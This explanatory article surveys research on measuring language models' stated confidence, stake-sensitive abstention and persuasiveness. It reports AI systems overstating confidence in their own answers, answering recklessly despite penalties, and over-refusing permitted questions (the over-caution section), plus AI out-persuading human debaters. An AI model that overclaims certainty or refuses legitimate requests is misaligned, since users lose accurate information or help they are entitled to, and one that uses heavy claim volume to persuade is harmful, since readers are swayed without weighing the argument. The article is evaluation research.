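To score prose, an evaluator first has to assign a probability to each phrase that expresses confidence, and can then apply the same formulas as before. Suppose readers take "certainly" to mean 95% and "possibly" to mean 40%. A model says "certainly" in 50 answers and is right in 40 of them, and says "possibly" in another 50 and is right in 20. "Possibly" is perfectly calibrated, while "certainly" is 15 points too strong, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Flat assertions also need a value, because otherwise the evaluation will leave out the answers that sound most certain.

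The values can come from surveys in which people say what probability a phrase conveys to them. Xia and colleagues used a list of 13 phrases with values taken from 2023 work by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider on how people perceive such words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead prints a probability range beside each phrase and asks the model to choose one. The two dictionaries agree fairly well on strong phrases but not on weak ones:

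| Phrase | Value used by Xia and colleagues | Range in *Causal Evidence* |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–100% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–90% |
| Likely | 70% | 60–70% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 30–40% |
| Chances are slight | 10% | 20–30% |

Showing the model the numeric range for each confidence word ensures that the model and the evaluator define the words the same way. But the test then becomes another way of asking for a number, and it doesn't measure how a listener who has never seen the ranges would interpret the words.

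A list of phrases also can't handle a sentence such as "It's probably Lyon, though I'm not at all sure". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore have several language models read the whole sentence and estimate how likely it makes the answer sound. Since readers differ, the researchers keep the spread of the estimates as well as the average. They fit a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α ÷ (α + β), is the perceived confidence, and the sum α + β is larger when the estimates are closer together.

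Faithfulness Divergence treats whether the answer is correct as one more observation, updates the curve of perceived confidence, and measures how far it moves. It then multiplies this distance by α + β, so that a wrong answer scores higher when readers agree on how confident it sounds. In one comparison, wrong answers that sounded 81% sure, with close agreement among readers, scored 2.93, while those that sounded 66% sure, with little agreement, scored 0.49. The measure seems sensible for a product with many users, because a misleading sentence does more damage when nobody reads it as doubtful.

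Yeh and colleagues also convert confidence scores back into words. They collected hedges from three leading models, had another model insert each hedge into statements that cannot be verified, and scored how confident the results sounded. When an answer sounds too sure, their system estimates a better-calibrated confidence, finds hedges of about that strength, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. In tests on five open models of up to about 31 billion parameters, this improved calibration by 58% at best. Anyone using judge models this way should still have people score a sample, since the hedges are meant for people.

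All this assumes that a model uses its hedges consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told 13 models to hedge when uncertain and tested them on 11 sets of questions. They measured the confidence each phrase expressed in each model rather than assuming what it should mean. For each sentence, they had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict that sentence. They then averaged this figure over every sentence with "I think" to get the confidence that "I think" expresses in that model.

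A phrase's value from one set of questions predicted the model's confidence with an average error of 8 to 16 points on similar questions and 12 to 29 points on a different kind of question. A dictionary made with trivia questions may therefore not work for medical ones. Different phrases also had similar values. Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked their phrases across tasks came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

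For these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. An evaluator with little time could reasonably just compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers. However, this study measures confidence by how consistently a model agrees with itself, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time would rightly count as highly confident despite being wrong.

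### How much depends on the question

Small changes in wording can change a model's stated confidence a lot. Xia and colleagues asked models for their confidence in seven ways, varying the scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, 0 to 10), the noun ("probability", "confidence", "certainty") and the format, including lists of phrases. They scored robustness as 1 minus the typical variation in a model's confidence. The average score was 0.913, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. When they reworded only the instructions for answering (such as "answer the question"), the score was 0.986, or about 1.4 points. Stated confidence varied less in larger models.

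Averages can hide extreme cases. Xia and colleagues put one question to a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters in ten slightly different ways. The question described the element with the symbol Ti and asked for its name. The model gave the same answer each time, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% the other five.

The confidence a model states in an answer also depends on whether the answer appears to be its own or the user's. Chat models receive conversations in which each message is labelled as the user's or the model's, so researchers can put any answer under either label. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (June 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions and six open models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They presented each of the four options once as the model's answer and once as the user's, and asked the model how likely that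 option was to be correct.

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The difference averaged 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases from "very low" to "very high". With percentages, it ranged from under 2 to 35 points across models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures, respectively. Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals were between 135% and 243% when the options appeared as the user's answers, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

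This is surprising, because chat models have a reputation for agreeing with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That reasoning can't be sound in this experiment, because the researchers chose the answers. The wording also differed slightly ("your answer" versus "the answer"), so the label may not explain the whole effect.

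One recommended method is to present a model's answers as the user's when asking for confidence, which reduced overconfidence without retraining. This is worth doing in a system that needs the best available estimate. It is the wrong choice for measuring what users experience, since a user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking about the model's own answer. Evaluations should therefore publish the exact prompt along with the scores.

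### Predicting a score and then reviewing it

Asking a model about each answer separately does not show whether it notices that it did badly on a whole task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that tested this, published in *Memory & Cognition* in 2025. The researchers compared people with four chatbots, ChatGPT, Bard (later Gemini), and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku, using the versions current over two years of data collection. The tasks were answering trivia questions, predicting the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches, as in Pictionary. Both the people and the chatbots estimated their scores before and after doing the tasks.

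Both people and chatbots expected to do better than they did, but people lowered their estimates afterwards. Someone who predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically then estimate about 16, according to the lead author, Trent Cash. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 sketches out of 20, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

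Gemini was the most overconfident model. Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the others, and ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of 20 sketches on average, about as many as people did. These models are now old, so the study can't show that the leading models of late 2026 would fail in the same way. But the test is easy to repeat, and it measures something that ECE and AUROC miss, which is how accurately a model estimates its own score after a task. A model could rank its answers perfectly from surest to least sure and still greatly overestimate how many it got right.

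### Is there anything to report?

The Carnegie Mellon result is consistent with the argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) that a language model only ever computes which token is likely to come next, and has no separate process for monitoring its own errors. On this view, a model, unlike a person, can't notice that it doesn't know something and withhold judgement. When it writes "I'm not sure", it is producing a common phrase, not reporting an internal state.

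The paper is clearly right that a model can learn to imitate the many people in its training text who say they are not sure, without any connection to its own reliability. That is a good reason not to take a hedge at face value. But experiments can test the claim that models cannot track their own reliability, and the paper offers only a conceptual argument for it.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, March 2026) tested three families of models with seven or eight billion parameters. As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar looked for a weighted sum of these numbers, known as a linear probe, that would predict how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts. In one Qwen model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned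 confidence.

They then built a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions line up. A value of 1 means they are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04. So the model's activations contained information about its accuracy, but its stated confidence seemed to come mostly from something else.

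That number is less striking than it looks, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar checked for this by comparing sets of ten directions for each signal, and found them about as far apart as random sets. This supports the claim that the two signals have no special connection inside the model, but they could still rise and fall together on real questions, which is what AUROC measures.

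Their intervention is stronger evidence. Adding a multiple of a confidence direction to the activations raised or lowered the stated confidence. For one Mistral model on mathematics problems, it moved the stated confidence from 65% to as much as 99% or as little as 23%. They then used the accuracy probe, which reads the activations, to choose the multiple for each question. This corrected most of the calibration error on mathematics problems. The ECE fell from 35 points to 3 for Mistral, from 36 to 11 for Qwen and from 15 to 4 for Llama.

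Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to express it. "Knowledge" may be too strong a word, because the researchers fitted the probe using the right answers, so it may pick up information in the activations that the model itself cannot use. The probe also reads the activations before the model starts to answer, so it may detect that a question is of a difficult kind rather than that a particular answer is wrong. Nobody has shown that the same holds for much larger models or for long, open-ended writing.

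Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no internal signal of its own reliability. Other 2026 work, by Dharshan Kumaran and others, also suggests that such a signal exists. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarises that work as showing that models compute a confidence while generating an answer, store it near the answer and retrieve it when asked, and that it contains information the token probabilities lack. None of this requires a model to monitor itself as a person does. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, accepts their warning about persuasive answers but objects to matching human and machine judgement stage by stage, as if each human stage must have a counterpart in the machine. One can check a model's stated confidence against its accuracy even if the model has no self-awareness.

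The dispute matters less to an evaluator than it seems to, because stated confidence is worth reporting if it separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever produces it. In Xia and colleagues' tests it did so weakly, with an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The accuracy probe is mainly useful to developers, because it needs access to a model's activations and a set of questions with known answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that the harm remains even when answers are accurate and calibrated, because a finished, fluent answer lets people skip the work of judging it. Measuring the model alone can't settle that claim, because it is about how people respond to answers.

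## Testing whether caution rises with the stakes

A well-calibrated model still has to decide when to answer. Risk judgement is the ability to consider both how likely an answer is to be wrong and how serious the error would be, and on that basis to answer, hedge, ask a question or refer the person to somebody else. Calibration covers only the likelihood of error. A model that answered every question and gave an accurate probability that each answer was right would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not be exercising any risk judgement.

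Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast an invented acronym with an invented elevator capacity limit in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument that Nature published in May. The acronym wastes somebody's time, while an overstated limit could get people killed.

### One confidence, three decisions

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the model has an 85% chance of being right. A wrong answer to a trivia question loses 1 point, and a wrong drug dose loses 50. Declining to give the dose loses nothing if the person can ring a pharmacist, but it might lose 20 points in an emergency with nobody else to ask.

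| Question | Expected score if the model answers | Score if it declines | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.85 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.70 | 0 | Answer |
| Drug dose, pharmacist available | 0.85 − 0.15 × 50 = −6.65 | 0 | Refer |
| Drug dose, nobody else to ask | 0.85 − 0.15 × 50 = −6.65 | −20 | Answer, and state the doubt |

The model should give the dose only if it is more than 98% sure when a pharmacist is available, but 59% is enough in the emergency. These thresholds depend on invented values for how bad each outcome would be. In a real test, someone who knows the field has to set those values before seeing any results.

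Most tests give no penalty for declining to answer, but outside a test, declining often has a downside. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched lawyer shows should say "I don't know", but one who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer.

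### How to run the test

The evaluator asks the same questions several times and changes only the stakes. One way is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, so the evaluator can calculate the right decision. The other is to describe consequences. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) did this by adding a sentence such as "This is critical for my career" to raise the stakes of a question, or a casual sentence to lower them. This is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely give a chatbot a scoring rule, but nobody can say exactly what confidence threshold "critical for my career" implies. It is worth running both tests, because the second can show whether caution rises with the stakes but not whether it rises enough.

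1. Ask each question with no stakes mentioned and no option to decline. Record the answer, whether it is right, and the model's confidence.
2. Ask it again in a fresh conversation at each level of stakes, and allow the model to decline, hedge, ask for information or refer the person on.
3. Have graders who can't see the stakes sort the replies into those categories.
4. For each level, find the confidence at which the model is as likely to decline as to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* estimates this indifference point by fitting a curve to the model's decisions. It should be near 50% when an error costs 1 point and near 90% when it costs 9.

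The evaluator should also look at individual questions. If a model declines a question when the stakes are low but answers it when they are high, it isn't following any consistent rule, even if its average behavior looks sensible.

The meaning of a hedge shifts with the stakes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that people hedge more when they discuss serious consequences, such as bad financial decisions, and that listeners allow for this. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. This is another reason not to score medical warnings with a phrase dictionary built from trivia questions.

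### Raising the penalty

In several tests, raising the penalty for wrong answers hardly changed what models did. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medical licensing exams and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets one answer in ten wrong loses about 9 points per question on average. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better.

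In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same flat pattern in ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which they count as another sign that the models lack cost awareness. That criticism seems mistaken, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

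In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the penalty rose. Stating the one-point penalty in the question also raised every model's score at that penalty; Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 the models still answered far too often. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

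These results may differ because the questions were different. A model might find it easier to recognise that it doesn't know an obscure fact than that a solution to a problem is flawed. The instructions may also explain the difference, since Kalai and colleagues told the models the confidence threshold, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues stated the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold.

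Wording matters a great deal, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, showed in November with 12 versions of four small open models (three to eight billion parameters). All the instructions below except the permission to abstain set the same threshold, 75%:

| Instruction | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| The threshold rule, plus a request to keep the reply short | 9% |
| The threshold rule as Kalai and colleagues word it | 20% |
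| The rule expressed as point penalties | 24% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The threshold rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The stakes had almost nothing to do with the jump from 20% to 91%. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often as the penalty for errors rose. An evaluator who mentions "I abstain" only in the high-stakes prompt could easily credit a model with excellent risk judgement that it doesn't have.

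Moon also compared decisions on the same question across five thresholds. On average, 13.5% of questions got a set of decisions that no fixed belief about the answer could justify, and the worst model's share was 40%. These are small models, and the Nature results suggest that larger ones respond more. Even so, in eight other open models of up to 32 billion parameters, the same rise in threshold changed abstention by less than five points.

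### Where the decision goes wrong

A model could fail this test because it can't do the arithmetic, has no useful estimate of its own accuracy, or doesn't combine the two. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 to separate these explanations. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the only sensible policy was to refuse every question. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues offered the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

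So the arithmetic was not the main problem. Splitting the task into three separate requests (answer the question, estimate confidence in the answer, decide whether to submit it) helped considerably. On medical exam questions with an 8-point penalty, it raised GPT-4o's score from 0.16 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect.

Moon also told the small models the probability that their own answer was correct, but they still barely adjusted to the threshold. The larger Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded much more to a stated probability. But when they had to judge their own answers unaided, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about three points. So a model's response to a supplied probability doesn't reliably predict how it will behave when it has to estimate the probability itself.

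Wang and colleagues recorded the model's stated confidence and kept its answer only if that confidence was above the threshold for the penalty, rather than letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised the scores of all ten models under penalties of 10 or more. They conclude that models have usable information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

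The paper's results support only part of that conclusion. All ten models still scored below zero after the correction, so they would have done better by never answering. Their confidence figures were far too high for even a sound decision rule to help much. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, averaged 89% confidence, with an expected calibration error of 50 points.

Adjusting the models' confidence before applying the threshold works better, but only if the adjustment is based on similar questions. When Moon adjusted the small models' confidence using questions of the same kind and applied the threshold outside the model, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. When an adjustment based on one set of trivia questions was applied to a set with more obscure facts, it did worse at the 75% threshold than always abstaining.

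### Over-caution is also an error

A test that penalises only reckless answers rewards a model for never answering, as the hallucination rate does. But models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a result from *Causal Evidence* in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions, despite being told to answer whenever it was more than 10% confident. Wu and colleagues describe a case where a model was 95% confident and faced an 8-point penalty for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, but the model treated the possible loss as outweighing the gain.

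Regret puts both kinds of error on one scale by measuring how many points a model can expect to lose by not taking the better option. In the earlier example, giving the drug dose when a pharmacist is available has a regret of 6.65, and refusing the trivia question has a regret of 0.70. Wang and colleagues divide regret by 1 plus the penalty to average it across different penalties. This changes the figures to 0.13 and 0.35, which makes refusing the trivia question look nearly three times as bad as giving the dangerous dose. Evaluators who want to measure harm should report the undivided figure.

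Researchers should also calculate regret from how often the model is actually right. Wang and colleagues use the model's stated confidence, which makes overconfident models look better than they are. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models, largely because it stated 94% confidence on average, though most of its answers were wrong.

To find out what caution costs, the evaluator needs to know which right answers the model withheld. Zong and colleagues let a model abstain and then make it guess anyway. They compared a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain with their own prompt, which asks for a confidence figure, announces payoffs and adds some principles about truthfulness. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on questions about mostly obscure facts:

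| | Plain instruction | I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 29% | 56% |
| Share of its wrong answers withheld | 88% | 64% |
| Share of its right answers withheld | 53% | 19% |
| Right answers given, per 100 questions | 23 | 36 |
| Wrong answers given, per 100 questions | 6 | 20 |

The share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld measures how well the model chooses what to withhold. The result is 0.35 for the plain instruction and 0.44 for I-CALM, while a model that abstained at random would get about 0. Zong and colleagues say the plain instruction causes excessive abstention. For GPT-5 mini, that depends on the stakes, because the plain instruction gives the higher score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about one point. The criticism clearly holds for Llama-3-8B, which answered 0.2% of the questions under the same instruction.

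A high abstention rate can also be reasonable. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of their factual questions when the prompt included no scoring rule. When they told it that errors carried no penalty, this fell to 1.5%. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but wrong ones rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been withholding bad guesses.

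In described situations, models tend to respond less appropriately when the stakes are low. *ContextAdapt* (2026) gave 12 models matched scenarios and rated 93.7% of responses appropriate when the stakes were high, but 83.4% when they were low. The two rates differed by more than 20 points in 43 of the 144 combinations of model, subject area and value, and in 38 of those the high-stakes rate was higher. The scenarios test values such as honesty and confidentiality, so a poor response to a low-stakes scenario isn't always over-caution. The pattern sometimes reversed, as with confidentiality towards individuals, which models handled appropriately in 95.9% of low-stakes cases and 81.0% of high-stakes ones.

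Making a model more cautious in every situation doesn't solve the problem. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activations to increase its caution. When asked about buying a laptop, the adjusted model advised considering long-term financial goals and whether the expense was truly necessary.

### Advice about health

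Medical exam questions supply all the facts and have one right answer, but patients leave things out. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, complains that papers reporting impressive model performance usually assume perfect data, and quotes the Arise report's finding that leading models "break down when uncertainty, missing information, or changing context is introduced". A health test therefore needs to include cases where the right response is to ask a question, and to give credit for asking it.

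Models can also explain risk less well when a situation is more severe. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites 2025 work by Jackson and others, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Users in those situations most need to know how likely the bad outcome is.

*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) examined 876 responses from older open models to questions about children's health. All responses with at least two hedging phrases referred the parent to a professional, and none contained an inappropriate diagnosis. Of those with fewer hedges, 94% made the referral and 9% contained an inappropriate diagnosis. Hedging was a useful indicator of safety in this study, but it is a poor target because a developer could add two hedges to every response, even one about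 a minor injury such as a grazed knee, without improving any diagnosis.

A better test uses pairs of cases that differ in one warning sign. For example, a parent describes a child with a fever in one case, and the same child with a fever and a stiff neck in the other. Clinicians decide in advance which cases are urgent, then grade the model's advice for missed emergencies, omitted risks and needless referrals. If a model recommends hospital for 95% of the urgent cases and 90% of the harmless ones, it hardly distinguishes between them.

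Testing whether a model overstates evidence requires a separate check. Medical reviewers already rate the evidence behind many treatments from high to very low certainty. An evaluator can ask the model about treatments at each level and have experts judge whether its wording becomes more tentative as the evidence gets weaker.

### Agents that act

When a model works as an agent, paying bills or changing files for somebody, stopping to ask is the equivalent of abstaining. Asking also inconveniences the person, so the agent should act alone only when the chance of a mistake times the harm it would cause is less than the inconvenience of asking.

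Suppose an agent is 97% sure that an invoice is genuine, and checking takes $5 of a manager's time. Paying a $100 invoice without checking has an expected loss of $3, so the agent should pay it. For a $10,000 invoice the expected loss is $300, so the agent should ask first. It should start asking at about $167, where the expected loss equals the cost of checking. An evaluator can test this by varying only the amount on the invoice and recording where the agent starts to ask. An agent that asks about a $20 invoice is wasting the manager's time, while one that pays a $4,000 invoice without asking is accepting an expected loss of $120 to avoid a $5 check.

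The studies above scored answers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents, but they give a good reason to test what an agent does rather than what it recommends. The models in Wu and colleagues' study chose well in a plain gamble but badly when the same payoffs applied to their own answers. An agent might likewise state the right policy on invoices and then not follow it. *ContextAdapt* compares models as advisers with models as decision-makers. An evaluator could do the same with the invoices by asking the model in one run whether a colleague should pay, and giving it access to a simulated account in another.

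## Measuring how persuasive a model is

Measuring persuasion requires human participants, whereas an evaluator can measure accuracy, confidence and caution with little more than a model and an answer key. An automated test can identify persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but their effect depends on the reader, the reader's existing views and the setting. Gausen (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this point in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* and calls randomised experiments the gold standard.

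### The standard experiment

Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a conversation with a persuader or a chat about something unrelated. Afterwards they rate the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. After the conversations, the persuaded group averages 58 and the control group 47. The persuaded group moved 13 points, but 2 of those points would have appeared anyway, so the effect is 58 − 47 = 11 points.

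Ratings can change without persuasion, especially if the evaluator picks people for their strong opinions, since some will have given a rating a little higher than usual that day. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory. Those who discussed it with a chatbot lowered their belief by 14.6 points on average, but a control group that talked about firefighters, medical care or cats and dogs also lowered theirs, by 1.4. For a similar reason, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) warns against treating before-and-after changes as persuasion, since its chatbot argued against nearly everyone's starting position.

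The first rating is still worth collecting because people who start out higher tend to finish higher, and adjusting for this makes the estimate more precise. This adjustment is easily confused with measuring the change itself. Stafford (2025) confused the two in *Language models are persuasive* when describing two earlier experiments, and added a correction after a reader noticed the mistake and one of the researchers explained the method.

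### Choices that change the result

Comparing a chatbot told to persuade with an ordinary chatbot on the same topic measures only how much the instruction to persuade adds. The ordinary chat is not a neutral control, because such chats can shift political views even without that instruction.

The measured effect also depends on which issues are tested. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 British policy positions from a pool of 688, chosen because chatbots had already proved persuasive on them. This was sensible because the study tested whether people resist more when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them, which is hard to detect on issues where chatbots don't change people's views. But the effect size on those 60 issues would be a poor guide to the other 628.

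In that study, disclosing the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive, and in the AI literacy study, a short general warning did too. But when Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evaluators should therefore tell participants whatever users of the real product would know.

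People who quit an experiment early can distort the result. In one of Costello and colleagues' experiments, 5.1% of those assigned to a full conversation left before the final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who got a single message. If those who leave dislike being argued with, those who remain will look easier to persuade. A simple check is to count everyone who left as unmoved, which in this experiment lowered the effect of the conversation only from about 13 points to 12.5.

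The evaluator also needs something to compare the effect with. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. That comparison is useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it doesn't show whether a model argues better than people do, because an advertisement can't answer objections. To test that, an evaluator has to recruit people who are good at arguing and give them an incentive to persuade.

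### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasiveness in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, collected between October 2025 and May 2026. Three of its four experiments dealt with ten British policy questions. Listeners typically exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

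The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to use and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best could win £1,000, and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. The tournament entrants in the table were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

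| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The margins of error on the AI's lead are about 1.5 points either way, so the lead is well supported, but the ranking of the human groups is less certain. No individual human beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain. Among listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

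For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but were only about 1 point more persuasive, which could be chance. (In their first experiment the debaters had trailed the AI by 6.0 points. That is the figure to set beside the 4.1, since the 4.6 in the table uses AI conversations from all three experiments.)

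Limiting the AI's message length and speed did more to close its lead over human debaters than coaching the debaters did. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

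That makes the result depend heavily on the medium. A typed chat favors a chatbot that writes five times as much as a person in a fraction of the time. To stop people from submitting AI-written text, the researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which kept debaters from using prepared paragraphs. The persuaders were all strangers to their listeners. The result therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a trusted doctor or a canvasser at the door.

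### Money, and ten months later

A listener gives up nothing by moving a slider, so the fourth experiment measured donations. People talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give away. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

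Compared with the control group, people gave about 21p more after talking with Claude and about 7p more after talking with a canvasser. The gap of roughly 15p is well established, with a margin of about 3p. The claim that Claude was three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. People might also be more generous with a £1 bonus from a research study than with a monthly direct debit.

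Most of the change in opinion had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Donors received a new £1 about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, and by then it made no detectable difference whether they had talked with Claude or a canvasser.

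The researchers point out that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as listeners saying what the researchers wanted to hear. That argument applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. The 11 points that vanished could have been real changes of opinion that faded, or politeness, and the follow-up doesn't show which. Some changes in belief seem to last longer. Costello and colleagues cite their 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, in which the effect had changed little after two months. An evaluator who can run only one follow-up should probably schedule it for the time of the decision that matters, such as an election or a renewal date.

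### Is it the facts or the confidence?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by providing more information. They measured claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation, with software that extracted each claim and searched the web to verify it. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted to human length and speed. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation, since the restricted AI scored about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much listeners felt they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for being enjoyable and understanding.

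Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, average claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a detectable advantage over humans. But averaging over hundreds of conversations smooths out most of the differences between people, so a claim count would predict the effect on any one listener far less well. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random, and the limit on the AI reduced the length and speed of its responses along with the number of claims. The best evidence that claims matter more than length is that they predicted persuasion better than word counts did when the researchers included both in one model.

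Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could work in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is in it. The data don't show which explanation is right, but the last would be much more worrying than the second.

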